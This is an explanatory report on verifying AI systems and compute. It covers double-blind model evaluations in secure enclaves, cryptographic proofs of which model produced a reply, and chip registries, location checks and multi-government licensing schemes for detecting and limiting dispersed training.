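Enclaves make one kind of oversight easier. A safety institute that tests a closed model normally sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can see them. If the questions end up in training data, later scores mean little. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. The developer could instead give the institute the weights, but few are willing to. Trask and colleagues put both the questions and the weights in an enclave:

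1. The tester and the developer write their code, using dummy versions of each other's material where necessary.
2. One of them rents a sealed machine. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both check the machine's attestation and upload their code, along with the questions or the weights.
4. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Either side may black out trade secrets if the machine confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
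5. The machine runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in which OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. They used no real secrets, running GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but moving the material and running the test took only 71 seconds of that.

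*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links a model's test score to its later use. An enclave publishes the score in a public log with fingerprints of the model and the test. When someone later sends a prompt, another enclave can attest that the model answering it is the one that got that score. The team tried the testing part on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three public tests. Their enclaves couldn't use GPUs, so 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. Slow processors explain most of that 48-fold gap, since a similar set-up without an enclave cost $2.61. Sealed GPUs should close much of the gap.

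In 2026 Google DeepMind allowed tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, this was the first time both sides had trusted the method with real secrets.

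Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the extra computing below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. A regulator planning hundreds of tests a year would therefore need lawyers and programmers more than chips.

The 2026 trial was less independent than its name suggests, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of the trial's code also stayed hidden, because rewriting the model with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The method assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against a customer, but here the cloud company was also the company under test. A neutral company's cloud would protect the test questions better, as Microsoft's did in 2024, but the developer would have to trust that company's safeguards to protect its weights.

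Size is the next obstacle. Flash Lite ran on a single H100, while testing the largest models will require sealed clusters.

Buyers could use the same method. MLCommons has tested encrypted medical-imaging models inside Google's sealed machines, so a health ministry could try a company's model on its own patients' scans before paying for it. Inspectors could also examine training data. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes outsiders studying an unpublished training dataset through OpenMined's software. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

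### Proving which model answered

A provider could pass a test with one model and then give customers a cheaper one. Encryption can't reveal the switch, but cryptographic proofs can, because checking a calculation may take far less work than doing it.

In the earlier example, a server multiplied the inputs 5 and 6 by a table of weights, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and got 17 and 39. A checker could pick two secret random numbers, say 2 and 5, and use them to combine the rows in advance: 2 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, 4) = (17, 24). When the server returns its answer, the checker calculates 17 × 5 + 24 × 6 = 229 from the inputs and 2 × 17 + 5 × 39 = 229 from the answer. If the server had returned 17 and 40, the second figure would have been 234 and the check would have failed. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the server does about 17 million multiplications per answer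 and the checker about 8,000.

*Maverick* (2026) uses precomputed totals like these to let a user's computer check a model on a remote server. For Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 gigabytes, the user stores 3.3 gigabytes and the server does no extra work. Someone has to compute the totals from the weights, which is easiest with an open-weight model.

A regulator or court would need a proof that anyone can check. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that produces one. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it commits to a record of the whole calculation, which it can't change afterwards. It then shows that random combinations of the entries obey the model's arithmetic. The provider can't choose convenient combinations, because they depend on the record. The proof is also zero-knowledge, so anyone can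 check it without seeing the weights.

Solberg built a rival system for the company MoonMath.ai and described it in *Sable* (2026). The FlashProve figures are from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
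| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary processing | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two teams measured GPU time against different software, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Both systems are much faster than what was available a year earlier, when *DiFR* (2025) cited 2,646 seconds of proving per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

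Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If each of the ministry's 3,750 daily summaries fitted within that length, proving them all would cost $240 a day. The ministry could instead request proofs for 100 replies, chosen at random after the provider had sent them. This would cost $6.40 and have a 99.4% chance of exposing a provider that had used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies. Sable suits open-weight models because its proofs would gradually reveal secret weights. Solberg estimates that this would take about 20,000 proofs.

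Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary decimal arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. A provider would have to serve that version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's first choice 86% of the time. Performance on complete tasks may suffer less, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models came within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad exam.

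Some checks need less computation than a full proof but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the customer inspects a few random paths through the recorded calculation. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, but it assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces.

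According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the intended users of Anthropic's FlashProve include regulators who allow only approved models. FlashProve isn't ready for that, as it handles only short texts and no commercial Claude service uses it. A valid proof also wouldn't show that the request was harmless.

Governments might also want proof of what happened during training. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that developers and states may one day need to show one another that they have restricted risky AI development. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training for models of up to 13 billion weights. At that size, proving a check on 512 tokens takes about 131 seconds. Legal thresholds were meant to catch much larger models.

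### Finding dispersed training

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated that dispersed training could exceed every existing compute threshold, though at a higher price. Rahman also rated possible countermeasures, but the ratings are Rahman's own judgements, and no government has tried these measures against dispersed training.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
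|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

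A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands. It works well against dispersed training because such training is less efficient, so it needs more chips. Ansari adds that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so governments could register chips where they are made. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to account for.

Proposals for registering computing sites have usually counted only how fast the chips calculate. Rahman would also count memory, which limits the size of model a site can hold, and would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. He estimates that under this rule, someone avoiding registration would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that their costs would rise by about half.

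Rahman expects the rule to affect few ordinary users, but newer chips have much more memory. The ministry would have to register even a single server with eight B200s, which has about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Everyone who contributed to Covenant-72B would also have to register, but most of Pluralis's volunteers would not. The rule would therefore miss the home networks that are hardest to switch off, though the models they have trained so far are weak.

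Whistleblower schemes need no new technology and would work with the chips already in use. A dispersed operation needs more people to buy, install and maintain its machines, and any of them could report it. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and in 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report breaches of chip export rules. Rahman proposes similar rewards for reporting unauthorised training. Such rewards have little effect on people working for a foreign government.

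Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since one site could yield evidence about the others. Ansari rates inspections as ready to use now but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Financial investigators could also look for unexplained purchases, since large numbers of AI chips cost millions or billions of dollars.

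Limiting internet speeds would hinder dispersed training only if governments slowed household connections far below present levels. Monitoring traffic would achieve little, because most of it is encrypted and training need not produce unusual volumes.

### Chips that report their location or stop working

A registry shows where a chip should be, and a location check could confirm that it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a key that never leaves the chip and then sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

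Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. The H100 already has the security features this needs. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on these mechanisms, has called for a full prototype accurate to 100–500 kilometres. An early prototype exists, but it trusts the server's main processor, and researchers still have to assess what happens if someone extracts the signing key. The TEE.fail attack on Intel's attestation keys shows this is a serious concern.

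Time-limited licences would give the authorities direct control over a chip. The chip would store a licensing body's public key and run at full speed only with a valid licence signed by that body. The licence might expire on a date or after a set amount of computing. In one design from RAND, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The chip needn't be online, since its owner could install each new licence by hand. Manufacturers already use simpler versions. Intel sells licences that unlock features in some processors, and NVIDIA has restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips.

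Software location checks could be ready soon, but licences are much further off. Ansari found no working prototype of the on-chip counters that would measure how much computing a licence had used. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If they started now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. Many existing chips couldn't be upgraded.

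The owner of a chip could also tamper with it. Ansari argues that the controls needn't be tamper-proof, but that tampering should cost more than complying and leave traces that an inspector can find. Longview Philanthropy expects the controls to matter most against owners who would cheat only if they were unlikely to be caught. Typical companies can be held to the rules without such hardware, and an openly hostile state could probably defeat it.

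### Who controls the licences

A licence can be used to stop a chip from working, while a location check only shows where it is. If the chips needed a new licence every few months, even a ministry running an open model on its own machines would depend on whoever signed the licences, much as foreign users of Fable 5 depended on Washington in June 2026.

Ansari considers this a political objection that better engineering can't remove and doubts that many countries would accept remote shutdown. Even researchers who have designed such controls concede that states would see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty.

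Their reply is that several governments could share control, so that a licence would be valid only with enough of their signatures. If k signatures out of n are required, it takes n − k + 1 governments to stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five governments, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required | Governments that can keep a chip running | Governments that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
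| 1 of 5 | Any one | All five together |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one |

Requiring all five governments to sign would let any one of them shut off everyone's chips by refusing. Requiring only one signature would protect the ministry almost completely, but it would also let a single government license a dangerous training run. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise. It would protect the ministry from Washington acting alone, though not from Washington and two allies.

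Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists unsolved problems, including who would choose the governments, how they would guard their keys and what would happen if one failed to reply in time. Sharing the keys wouldn't remove the need to trust the chip maker, because a hidden function in the chip could bypass the signatures. Some researchers propose using published designs for the part that verifies licences. Members could then inspect the design, but they would still have to check that the factory had followed it.

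Importing countries might accept some of these controls if the alternative were getting no chips. Malaysia, which now needs American permission for most advanced AI chips, could reasonably agree, in return for easier supply, to chips that prove which country they are in, but still refuse chips that stop working without a foreign signature.
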